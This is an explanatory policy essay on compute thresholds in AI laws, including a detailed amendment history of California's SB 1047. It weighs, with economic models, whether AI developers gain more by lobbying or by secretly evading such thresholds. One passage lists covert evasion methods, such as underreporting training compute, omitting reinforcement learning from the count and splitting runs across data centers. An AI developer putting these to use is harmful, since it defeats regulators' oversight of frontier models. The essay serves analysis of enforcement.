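# How AI developers lobby to change compute thresholds, and whether lobbying costs them less than evasion

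## What is a compute threshold, and what can a developer do about one?

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power set in an AI law. A developer that uses more than that amount to train a model takes on duties that developers of smaller models do not have, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. The European Union, California and New York have adopted such thresholds since 2024, and a bill before the US Congress would add a federal one.

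The laws are aimed mainly at frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that train models at or near the largest current scale. A company that dislikes a threshold can work openly to change it or secretly train above it. Which option costs less depends partly on what the thresholds measure and what the laws require of developers who cross them.

### Counting a training run

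Training a language model means running a very large body of text through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers cut the text into tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. All of this is arithmetic. A single addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the run is the model's training compute. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a measure of how fast a chip works.)

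For ordinary language models a rule of thumb comes close to the true total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each training token. Producing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 that American lawmakers have favored. Doubling both the parameters and the text would quadruple the total to 1.44 × 10^26, which is above both thresholds.

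Engineers can also calculate the compute used in training by multiplying the speed of the machines by the time they run. An early version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At that theoretical maximum, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs leave much of this capacity unused, and at 40 percent efficiency the same job takes about a month.

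The rule of thumb covers only the main training run. Developers follow that run with fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Lawmakers have to decide whether this later work counts. It would count under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). A developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the main run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would exceed the bill's threshold of 10^26, but would fall below it if only the main run counted.

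### Why lawmakers picked compute

A legislator who wants to regulate a dangerous model before its release has few things to measure, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. But a developer has to decide the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the supply of chips before it starts training, so it can tell in advance whether a run will exceed a compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act relies on this in its definition of a frontier developer, which includes a company that has started a run of the relevant size but not finished it.

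Training with more compute also costs more money. On Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours if the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $140 million, so university groups and young startups do not cross a threshold that high by accident. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable, which is why developers keep paying for it.

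Compute is a poor guide to danger, however. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how regulators might set limits, grants that training compute is "relatively easy to measure" but calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk." This is because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is itself only a rough guide to the harm it might cause.

A compute threshold can miss capable models and catch unremarkable ones. Better training methods let a developer match last year's capability with less compute, so over time a fixed threshold misses models as capable as those it once caught. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, giving it some of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Many models also do better with more computing time to work on a question, which doesn't count as training. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, unremarkable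 models begin to cross the threshold. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a brief for the think tank Interface, calls the EU's figure "a crude proxy" that could bring the strictest duties to far more models than the drafters of the EU's guidance had in mind.

Lawmakers have tried to fix this. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes an early version of SB 1047 that covered any model above 10^26 FLOP and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The second test would cover efficient models that fall below the compute threshold. But it would also give up the certainty that made compute attractive, because engineers acting in good faith are much more likely to disagree about a model's future test scores than about the product of two known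 numbers.

The FRONTIER Act instead leaves the threshold to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review it at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. Yet the factors the Under Secretary would have to weigh include advances in algorithmic efficiency, which make smaller runs more capable and, taken alone, are a reason to lower the threshold.

Compute thresholds are easiest to defend when their role is limited. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats the threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out, with little effort, the models worth a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise warns against using a compute figure to decide directly whether a risk is acceptable. This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, as long as crossing it leads only to tests and reports. It is less useful for dangerous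 models below the threshold, since the filter doesn't select them for inspection.

### The main thresholds

Several of the rules below combine a compute threshold with a revenue test, so the heavier duties apply only if the developer's yearly revenue also exceeds a set amount.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026, unless dated | Duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government on training, safety tests and security |
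| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | In force; these duties apply since August 2025 | Model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26, with a cost test | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, audits |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, with a revenue test for heavier duties | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports |
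| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26, with a revenue test | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | Passed; awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026 | Safety and transparency duties close to those of SB 53 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (2026) | 10^26, with revenue and spending tests for heavier duties | Introduced in July 2026; under revision | Transparency and incident reports; for larger developers also a safety framework, audits and outside verification |

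The Illinois bill was still waiting for a signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state measures with an early federal draft. By July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office listed the Illinois measure with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as one of the state statutes that the FRONTIER Act was meant to displace. The federal bill may change a good deal, because *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte.

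No rule in the table forbids a developer to train a model because of its size. A developer that crosses a threshold has to file reports, write safety plans or undergo audits, but it may continue training. Two proposals would restrict development because of danger, and they use the operation count only to decide who is covered. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required a developer to hold off training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The FRONTIER Act, as Rep. Trahan's office summarizes it, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a particular model if the Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

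A rule that forbade training above a set amount of compute would be a training cap. The nearest thing to one in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But it defines superintelligence by abilities, such as continuing to operate when a person tries to shut the system down, and not by training compute.

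A developer would gain much more by secretly exceeding a training cap than by evading a reporting rule. Hiding a large training run from California would let a company avoid writing and following a public safety plan, along with some bad publicity when things go wrong. A company that evaded a cap would get a model it could not lawfully have at all. Evidence about how firms behave under reporting rules may therefore not fully carry over to caps.

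### Five responses

A developer whose next model will cross a threshold can comply. Some developers already do much of what compliance requires. Prović points out that the safety framework the EU expects resembles policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had written for themselves, and that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed early on to the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties.

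A developer can also lawfully avoid the rule by arranging its affairs so that the rule does not apply. The obvious method is to stop a training run just below the threshold, at 9 × 10^25 operations. Other methods depend on the rule's wording. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the FRONTIER Act, describes a gap in the earlier federal draft, whose tiers depended on revenue alone. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have trained frontier models without any obligations under it. The FRONTIER Act removes the revenue floor from its lowest tier. For the higher tiers, it adds up the revenue and spending of affiliated companies and counts development spending regardless of how it is recorded in the accounts. The drafters evidently expected developers to look for such gaps.

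Open withdrawal means publicly keeping a product or operation out of a jurisdiction because of its rules. Companies often only threaten to do this. Prović mentions AI providers that threatened to delay releases in Europe. At a conference in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that differing state rules could lead some services to leave states where compliance becomes too difficult. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he was referring particularly to smaller businesses. Most of those are far below 10^26 FLOP.

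Covert evasion means secretly breaking the rule. A developer might report less compute than it used, leave reinforcement learning out of the count, or split a run across several data centers so that no single supplier sees all of it. An early version of SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and to keep the records for seven years. Officials could then have compared the developer's figures with those records.

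Finally, lobbying covers every open attempt to change the rule, including letters, meetings, replies to official consultations, campaign spending and support for a rival bill. A company can lobby while also taking the other courses, and many comply with a law while asking for its repeal.

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for choices of this kind in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, organization or state that people depend on gets worse, they can leave, by buying elsewhere or emigrating, which he called exit. Or they can stay and complain in the hope of improvement, which he called voice. He also observed that voice is more effective when exit is a believable threat. This describes fairly well a developer that warns Brussels of delayed releases while asking for lighter rules.

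Lobbying is plainly voice and open withdrawal is exit, but covert evasion fits exit only loosely. The evading company escapes the duty, but it keeps selling in the jurisdiction and pretends to comply, so it runs a risk of discovery that a company that has left does not. Officials who see a product disappear from a market can tell that their rule has had a drawback and may reconsider it, whereas a successful evader looks to them like one more compliant firm. Because this gives them no reason to change the rule, the evader has to keep up the concealment for as long as the rule lasts.

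### What lobbyists can ask for

The simplest change a developer can request is a higher threshold. For example, it might urge the European Commission to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a measure that changes details of an EU law under powers the law gives it.

A developer can also try to leave the compute threshold unchanged but add another condition, such as a revenue or spending minimum, so that fewer companies above the threshold owe the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has revenue above $50 million. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin of Florida, who supports the bill, said that tying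 coverage to large research and development budgets would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape." A comparison of laws by their compute figures alone would miss this kind of change.

The most ambitious aim is to defeat the rule. A company can ask a governor to veto it, or ask Congress to preempt it, which means overriding state law with federal law. Tech trade groups have pressed for a single national standard for some time, with limited success so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws survive.

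Bills also fail for reasons that have little to do with developers, so the death of a threshold bill is not in itself evidence that a developer lobbied against it. Utah's HB 286 would have applied to models above 10^26 FLOP, with the heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). AI companies may well have been pleased, but the opposition on record came from the administration.

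## Why would a firm try to change a rule instead of secretly breaking it?

Economists usually treat breaking a rule as a choice like any other. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offense if its expected utility is higher than what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes to that person, weighted by how likely each one is. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary. In his view, offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but stand to gain and lose different things, so economists need no special theory of criminal psychology.

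Suppose that an offense brings a gain of Y, that the probability of conviction is q, and that the punishment is as bad as losing a sum F. The expected utility of the offense is then

q × U(Y − F) + (1 − q) × U(Y)

where U(x) is how much the person values an amount x. (Becker wrote p and f for q and F.) For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − qF, the gain minus the average penalty. A company that could save $10 million by hiding a training run, at a 10 percent risk of a $60 million penalty, would come out $4 million ahead on average. It would lose $10 million on average if the penalty were $200 million, or if the risk were one in three.

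People who dislike risk respond more to a heavier penalty than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of conviction, and the reverse is true of people who enjoy risk. Judges had long held that the chance of conviction deters criminals more than the severity of punishment does, which by Becker's reasoning implies that criminals on the whole enjoy risk. He cited estimates for seven felonies in the United States that also suggested this. But a company with a large business to protect probably dislikes a small chance of ruin, so a very large fine may deter it more than more frequent inspections would.

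Large fines have limits, however. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe, and no court can collect more than a company has. Becker also allowed for people's willingness to break the law to vary for reasons other than the penalty. A developer whose engineers refuse to falsify records may comply even when evasion would be profitable.

Becker's formula treats the law as fixed and has no term for an offender's attempts to change it. That is reasonable for burglars, who could not persuade a legislature to legalize burglary, but an AI developer can ask for a higher compute threshold.

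### Bribery and lobbying

*Bribes, Lobbying, and Development* (Harstad and Svensson, 2011) presents a mathematical model in which a firm facing a regulation can comply with it, bribe the regulator to get around it, or lobby the government to relax it. The 2006 working paper of the same title describes bribery as a way to "bend the rules" and lobbying as a way to "change the rules."

Whether a firm tries to change a rule or secretly breaks it depends largely on how long each solution lasts. A changed rule tends to stay changed, but an official who has taken one bribe cannot credibly promise never to ask for another. *Eight Questions about Corruption* (Svensson, 2005) points out that courts will not enforce a corrupt bargain, so the official may break it or charge twice for the same favor.

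Bribing officials to ignore a rule becomes more expensive as a firm grows. If a manufacturer pays an inspector $1 million a year to ignore a missing permit, then spends $50 million on new machinery at the same site, it has far more to lose from a closure, so the inspector can demand a far larger bribe. Economists call this a holdup problem. Bribery may be cheap for a firm with little invested, but a large firm's bribes can exceed the cost of obeying the rule, and a lasting change in the law becomes worth paying for.

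In the model, firms therefore bribe when a country is poor and tend to switch to lobbying once it is developed enough. But firms can foresee the larger bribes and may decide not to invest. If the holdup problem is severe enough, they never grow to the size at which lobbying is worthwhile, and the country stays poor and corrupt. According to *Bribes, lobbying and development*, The Journalist's Resource's summary of the 2011 article, tougher penalties make a firm at a given stage of development more likely to lobby, but they also raise the bribes that officials demand, which discourages investment.

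Harstad and Svensson's argument is purely theoretical. Campos and Giovannoni's *Lobbying, Corruption and Political Influence*, a 2006 working paper published in the journal Public Choice in 2007, provides evidence from actual firms. It uses a 1999 survey in which the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development interviewed managers and owners of 3,954 firms in 25 formerly communist countries.

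Campos and Giovannoni measured lobbying by whether a firm belonged to a trade association or lobby group, and about 24 percent did. They measured corruption by asking managers whether "firms like yours" typically made unofficial payments to officials worth 10 percent or more of their revenue. About 60 percent said yes to this question, which managers could answer without admitting wrongdoing.

Campos and Giovannoni found that firms reporting heavy bribery were about 3 percentage points less likely to belong to a lobby group, after adjusting for differences such as size, ownership and national income. They concluded that lobbying and corruption are substitutes, as Harstad and Svensson's theory implies. But the effect is small and barely statistically significant, and without the adjustments, reported bribery and lobby membership are almost uncorrelated.

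The survey also asked firms how much influence they had over the content of new laws and rules. Members of lobby groups reported considerably more influence than non-members over the executive, the legislature, ministries and regulatory agencies. Bribery had no statistically significant effect in any of 16 estimates, and the effect of lobbying averaged about ten times that of bribery.

This is good evidence that firms see lobbying as the better way to change a rule, but weak evidence on whether lobbying or bribery is the better way to escape one. A firm that pays an inspector to overlook a regulation has no need to influence its content. *Lobbying, Corruption and Other Banes* (Campos and Giovannoni, 2008) later based its analysis on this distinction between influencing the people who make rules and influencing those who enforce them. Membership is also a loose measure of lobbying, because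 a firm may join a trade association for the contacts and some countries made membership compulsory.

Other researchers have questioned whether lobbying and bribery replace each other. Damania and colleagues (2004), whose theory Campos and Giovannoni discuss, argued that firms lobby to keep law enforcement underfunded, which makes bribery easier. If so, lobbying and bribery should rise together. The survey provides weak evidence of the opposite. *Strong Firms Lobby, Weak Firms Bribe* (2009), another study based on firms' survey answers, found no correlation between a firm's political influence and its bribes, but did find that larger firms, older firms and those with fewer competitors had more influence and paid bribes less often.

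The contrast between rich and poor countries may also be too simple. *Lobbyism or bribery*, a book chapter, argues that lobbying is more common in poor, weakly regulated countries than most of the literature assumes.

### From bribery to secret evasion

Hiding a training run differs from bribery because a bribe needs an official's cooperation, while covert evasion works only if officials don't know about it. A developer that evades the rule therefore has no corrupt inspector who can come back for more money, but it has to pay for concealment and risks a penalty if officials find out.

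A developer that secretly breaks the rule still faces something like the holdup problem, because other people know what it did. Engineers who worked on the training run, or a supplier that rented out the chips, could report it or ask for favors in return for silence. The developer has more to lose from exposure as it builds more of its business on the hidden model.

The point about permanence applies best to compute thresholds. A higher threshold covers every later model, but a firm that evades the rule has to hide each new training run. If officials have a 20 percent chance of discovering any one run, and the chances are independent, they have a 59 percent chance of discovering at least one run out of four (1 − 0.8^4). A legislature can reverse a change won by lobbying, but supporters of the old rule would have to get it passed again.

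The survey results are harder to apply because all the firms operated in countries that had recently left communism, about half had fewer than 50 employees, and the questions were about payments to officials rather than hiding a regulated activity. The findings make it plausible that large, established companies prefer open influence, but they don't show how often such a company would cheat if it thought nobody would notice.

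### Putting the costs side by side

A simple formula can show when lobbying is worth more than evasion. Take a developer whose next model will cross a threshold, and count the value of complying as 0. The comparison needs six quantities:

- B is the value of escaping the duty.
- p is the chance that lobbying wins.
- L is the cost of lobbying.
- E is the extra cost of evading, mainly concealment.
- q is the chance that officials detect the evasion.
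- F is the loss if they do, including fines, legal costs and lost customers.

A developer that lobbies pays L whether it wins or loses. It gains B if it wins, with probability p, and complies if it loses, so lobbying is worth pB − L. A developer that evades gains B, pays E for concealment and has a probability q of losing F, so evasion is worth B − E − qF. This is Becker's Y − qF, where Y is B − E. If discovery would also force the developer to give up the benefit, F has to include that loss.

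Lobbying is better than evasion when pB − L is greater than B − E − qF, which rearranges to

E + qF > (1 − p)B + L

Lobbying is better for the developer than evasion if the full cost of evading, which is concealment plus the average penalty, is greater than the cost of lobbying plus the benefit the developer can expect to miss because lobbying may fail. Even then, the developer may not lobby, because complying may be better still. Lobbying beats compliance only if pB, the benefit multiplied by the chance that lobbying succeeds, is greater than L, the cost of lobbying.

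The two examples below use illustrative figures, in millions of dollars. One concerns a duty to report and the other a training cap.

| | Reporting duty | Training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Value of escaping the rule (B) | 10 | 5,000 |
| Chance that lobbying wins (p) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cost of lobbying (L) | 3 | 100 |
| Extra cost of evading (E) | 50 | 50 |
| Value of lobbying (pB − L) | 0 | 1,400 |
| Value of evasion before any penalty (B − E) | −40 | 4,950 |

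Hiding the run would cost the developer $50 million, while complying with the reporting duty would cost $10 million, so evasion loses $40 million even before any penalty. Lobbying would cost the same as complying, on average. A slightly better chance of winning would make lobbying worthwhile. At 40 percent, for instance, the developer could expect to save $1 million.

This result depends heavily on the $50 million cost of concealment. Hiding an entire run might well cost that much, but a developer could instead leave reinforcement learning out of its reported total, which takes only a false number on a form. If evasion cost nothing extra, it would be worth 10 − qF, and would beat both lobbying and compliance unless the expected penalty, qF, exceeded $10 million. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than $100 million.

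Under the training cap, evasion is worth 4,950 − qF, so it beats lobbying unless the average penalty, qF, exceeds $3.55 billion. For lobbying to be the better choice, the penalty itself would have to exceed $7.1 billion if officials had a 50 percent chance of discovering the run, or $35.5 billion if they had a 10 percent chance. Even with an average penalty of $1 billion, lobbying would need an 81 percent chance of success to match evasion.

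Complying with the cap is worth $0 to the developer, so if it could only comply or evade, it would evade unless the average penalty exceeded $4.95 billion. If the average penalty is between $3.55 billion and $4.95 billion, the developer would still evade if it couldn't lobby, but if it can, it prefers to stay within the law and lobby to change the cap.

The two examples differ mainly in B, the value of escaping the rule. When B is larger, a developer that lobbies instead of evading can expect to forgo a larger benefit, while hiding a run of a given size costs about the same. A penalty large enough to deter evasion of a reporting duty may therefore be far too small to deter evasion of a cap.

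All these figures are for a developer that is indifferent to risk. A cautious board would value evasion less than the formula implies, particularly if discovery could bankrupt the company. But delay reduces the value of lobbying, because a developer that wants its larger model this year gains less from a rule change that takes effect in two years, even if the change is certain.

### Leaving the lobbying to others

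A developer that successfully evades a compute threshold keeps the benefit to itself, but when lobbyists get the threshold raised, every developer near it gains, including those that paid nothing. Svensson makes the same point about an import tariff. An importer that bribes a customs official helps only itself, while importers that get the tariff abolished help the whole industry and any firm that enters it later.

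The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a firm is tempted to free-ride, leaving others to lobby and pay for it, when it will benefit from a rule change whether or not it contributes. If enough firms reason this way, nobody lobbies, even though all of them would be better off if they did. According to Campos and Giovannoni's summary, Olson argued that lobby groups are more likely to form where members can easily detect and discourage free riders.

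A developer deciding whether to lobby should count only the chance of success that its own effort adds. Suppose other developers' lobbying already has a 25 percent chance of success, and one more participant would raise this to 30 percent. Joining is then worth 0.05 × B − L. Under the reporting duty, the developer would lose $2.5 million by joining, so it should stay out and hope the others succeed. Under the training cap, it would gain $150 million, much less than the $1.4 billion in the earlier example, where lobbying had no chance without this developer.

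A developer that leaves the lobbying to others can comply while it waits, so free-riding doesn't in itself make evasion more attractive than lobbying. Under the cap, a developer that does no lobbying still has an expected gain of $1.25 billion from a 25 percent chance of a $5 billion benefit. But if every developer waits, nobody lobbies, and each must choose between compliance and evasion.

A rule change may also be worth less than a successful evasion because rivals can use it too. A company that secretly trained above a cap might be the only one with such a capable model. If the legislature lifted the cap, its competitors would train similar models and prices would fall. If this competition cut the value of the change from $5 billion to $2 billion, lobbying in the original example would be worth $500 million instead of $1.4 billion.

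Industries do lobby, though, and trade associations are one reason. Suppose that five developers would each gain $10 million from the repeal of a reporting duty, and that a $3 million campaign has a 30 percent chance of achieving it. A developer that paid for the campaign alone would only break even on average. If all five split the bill, each would pay $600,000 for an expected gain of $3 million. An association still has to persuade all five to pay, but it can offer other benefits, such as useful contacts, only to members.

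It also helps if the industry consists of a few large firms, because they can easily see which of them isn't contributing, and each may have enough at stake to pay for a campaign alone. Campos and Giovannoni recognized that small firms have their own reason to join a lobby group, since they have fewer ways to reach politicians directly. In their data, however, firms with at least 200 employees were about 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to be members than firms with fewer than 50. Frontier developers are few and mostly very large, so free-riding is probably a much smaller obstacle for them than for the many small companies that a low threshold might cover.

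A company can also lobby for a benefit its rivals won't share. Lowry and Volkova, who studied the lobbying of regulatory agencies, describe firms that seek exemptions, favorable wording or milder enforcement. If an exemption fits only one company, nobody else can free-ride on it, so the company has good reason to pay the whole cost of getting it.

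## How did lobbying change the threshold in California's SB 1047?

Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before the final votes in late August, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The compute threshold was 10^26 operations in both March and August, but legislators changed the rest of the definition of a "covered model," the bill's term for a model whose developer had duties under it. By August the definition included a minimum training cost and a separate test for fine-tuned models, and a state agency could revise the compute figures.

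Companies asked for some of these changes in letters that are now public, so readers can compare what they requested with what they got. It is harder to link lobbying to the changes that legislators made earlier in the year.

### How the definition changed

In March the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks, compared with a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance every year, a model trained in 2027 with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations would match the 2024 model, so the bill would cover it.

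Legislators deleted this clause on June 5. The June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer would estimate the cost itself, and the estimate had to be reasonable.

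The cost test made little difference at 2024 prices, because 10^26 operations cost about $140 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. But computing tends to get cheaper. Below about $1.43 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million, and the bill would not cover it. At 50 cents, a developer could use nearly 2.9 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. The bill would also have raised the $100 million threshold with inflation from 2026.

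The June 5 amendment therefore replaced a definition that would have covered smaller and smaller training runs as methods improved with one that would have exempted larger and larger runs as chips got cheaper.

Lobbying is a plausible cause of this change, but that is an inference. Frontier developers had an obvious interest in the change, but it is unclear who proposed it, and the company letters discussed below all came later. Wiener may just have wanted to reassure startups, since $100 million is much easier to explain to a small company than 10^26 operations.

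The June 5 version also set a threshold for fine-tuning. If a company fine-tuned someone else's model using more than 25 percent of the compute that went into the original, the result would have counted as a new model. Below that, it would have counted as a "derivative" of the original. The distinction would have determined whether the company that first trained the model or the company that changed it was responsible for the modified version.

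Two weeks later a committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, the new threshold was close to the old one of 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the fine-tuning needed to shift responsibility fell from 2.5 × 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^25.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was not confident in its own number. Its analysis for a June 18 hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. Yet OpenAI told its customers that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, begins to change a model's behavior. That is one 65-millionth of the original text. The original developer would have had to guarantee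 its model's safety against modifications that used almost a third as much compute as the smallest covered run, and the committee doubted that anyone could do this.

Some of the June amendments went against developers. The June 5 text exempted derivative models from most duties and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, but did not require the copy to belong to someone else. A developer could have trained a model, copied it onto other machines and claimed the exemption. The committee closed this loophole by making developers responsible for the models they trained and the copies they controlled.

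| Version | Test for a new model | Test for a fine-tuned model | Who could change the compute figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | Over 10^26 FLOP, or comparable expected performance | None | The legislature |
| June 5 | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Over 25 percent of the original model's compute | The legislature |
| Committee amendments, June 18 | Same | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 |
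| Final bill, August | Same | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 |

### Who would update the threshold?

The bill would have created the Frontier Model Division, a new state office to oversee developers. In June the committee gave the division the power to update both compute thresholds from 2027. The committee reasoned that nobody could know in advance whether the thresholds should rise or fall. A threshold of 10^26 operations would be too high if models trained with 10^25 one day became dangerous. But if models trained with 10^26 turned out to be harmless, the division would waste time on them while others trained models a thousand times larger.

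The committee limited the division's power to update the compute threshold. An update had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and had to apply to the models that posed the greatest risk. The division could not change the $100 million minimum. If training a dangerous model with 10^26 operations came to cost less than that, the legislature would have to pass another law to cover it.

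Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, attacked these provisions in a letter to Wiener on August 2. It called the threshold "arbitrary and shifting" and argued that the bill would soon cover many startups. It also complained that the division would have "unchecked discretion" to bring more of them under the bill.

Parts of this argument are weak. The firm noted that several startups it funded had raised well over $100 million to train models, but the bill counted only the computing cost of a single model, and a startup may have to spend its funding on several models and on staff. The firm also pointed out that at least three existing models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4, already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But that figure applied only to fine-tuning a model that was itself above 10^26, so exceeding it did not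 bring any of the three under the bill. The firm also claimed that the bill put no guardrails on the division, but the bill set criteria for updates and fixed the $100 million figure.

The three models do show that the frontier was closer to the threshold than the Assembly committee thought. The committee had put the most advanced models at about a tenth of the 10^26-operation threshold, but these three were at about a third of it or more. Andreessen Horowitz also cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the largest models would cross the threshold in less than a year.

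Its historical comparison was also good. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers by how many operations they could perform per second, and a modern smartphone would exceed those limits. A fixed compute threshold can become absurd in the same way. But this is a better argument against a threshold of 10^26 operations alone than against one that also requires those operations to cost over $100 million, because computing that a phone can do will never cost that much.

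Andreessen Horowitz was right that the fine-tuning test had no minimum cost. From 2027 the division could have lowered the figure of 3 × 10^25 operations as far as its criteria allowed, and a small company that adapted a large model might then have had the duties of a frontier developer. But the firm didn't suggest a different figure when it complained about the threshold.

Anthropic (2024) did. On July 23 it wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it could not support the bill as it stood but would if legislators made a long list of changes. Anthropic accepted 10^26 operations and $100 million as the starting point. It had two requests about the threshold:

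- Abolish the Frontier Model Division, and let the existing Government Operations Agency raise the threshold after public comment, so that the bill would cover fewer models over time.
- Treat a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10 percent of the cost of the original model, whichever was greater.

The Appropriations Committee approved an amended bill on August 15 by 11 votes to 3, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division and moved its three most important responsibilities, including responsibility for the compute threshold, to the Government Operations Agency.

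Anthropic got its choice of agency, but with broader powers than it wanted. The Legislature's final text required the agency to issue regulations updating both compute figures by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The agency could raise or lower the figures. Its updates had to cover models that posed "significant risk," a looser standard than the "greatest risk" of the June version. A Board of Frontier Models, which the August amendments enlarged from five members to nine, also had to approve the updates. One seat was for the AI industry and another for the open-source community, whose members publish models for anyone to use and modify. But nobody with a financial interest in a company the board regulated could serve.

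In practice, the agency would have had much more room to raise the main threshold than to lower it. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had cut the compute threshold to 10^25, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would still not have been covered, because it cost only about $42 million. So the cost test from June gave developers most of what Anthropic wanted from letting the agency only raise the threshold, at least while prices stayed near or below $2 per chip-hour.

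The final bill kept the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and added a requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Anthropic had asked for a cost threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's training cost, whichever was greater, but legislators adopted only the $10 million figure. For a model that cost $500 million to train, Anthropic's formula would have exempted fine-tuning that cost up to $50 million.

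The new $10 million minimum also had little immediate effect, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million at the same price per chip-hour. Its importance was in limiting the agency. Calvin stressed that no agency could change the $10 million figure, so small fine-tuning projects would never create obligations. This largely addressed Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that a regulator could extend the rules to startups.

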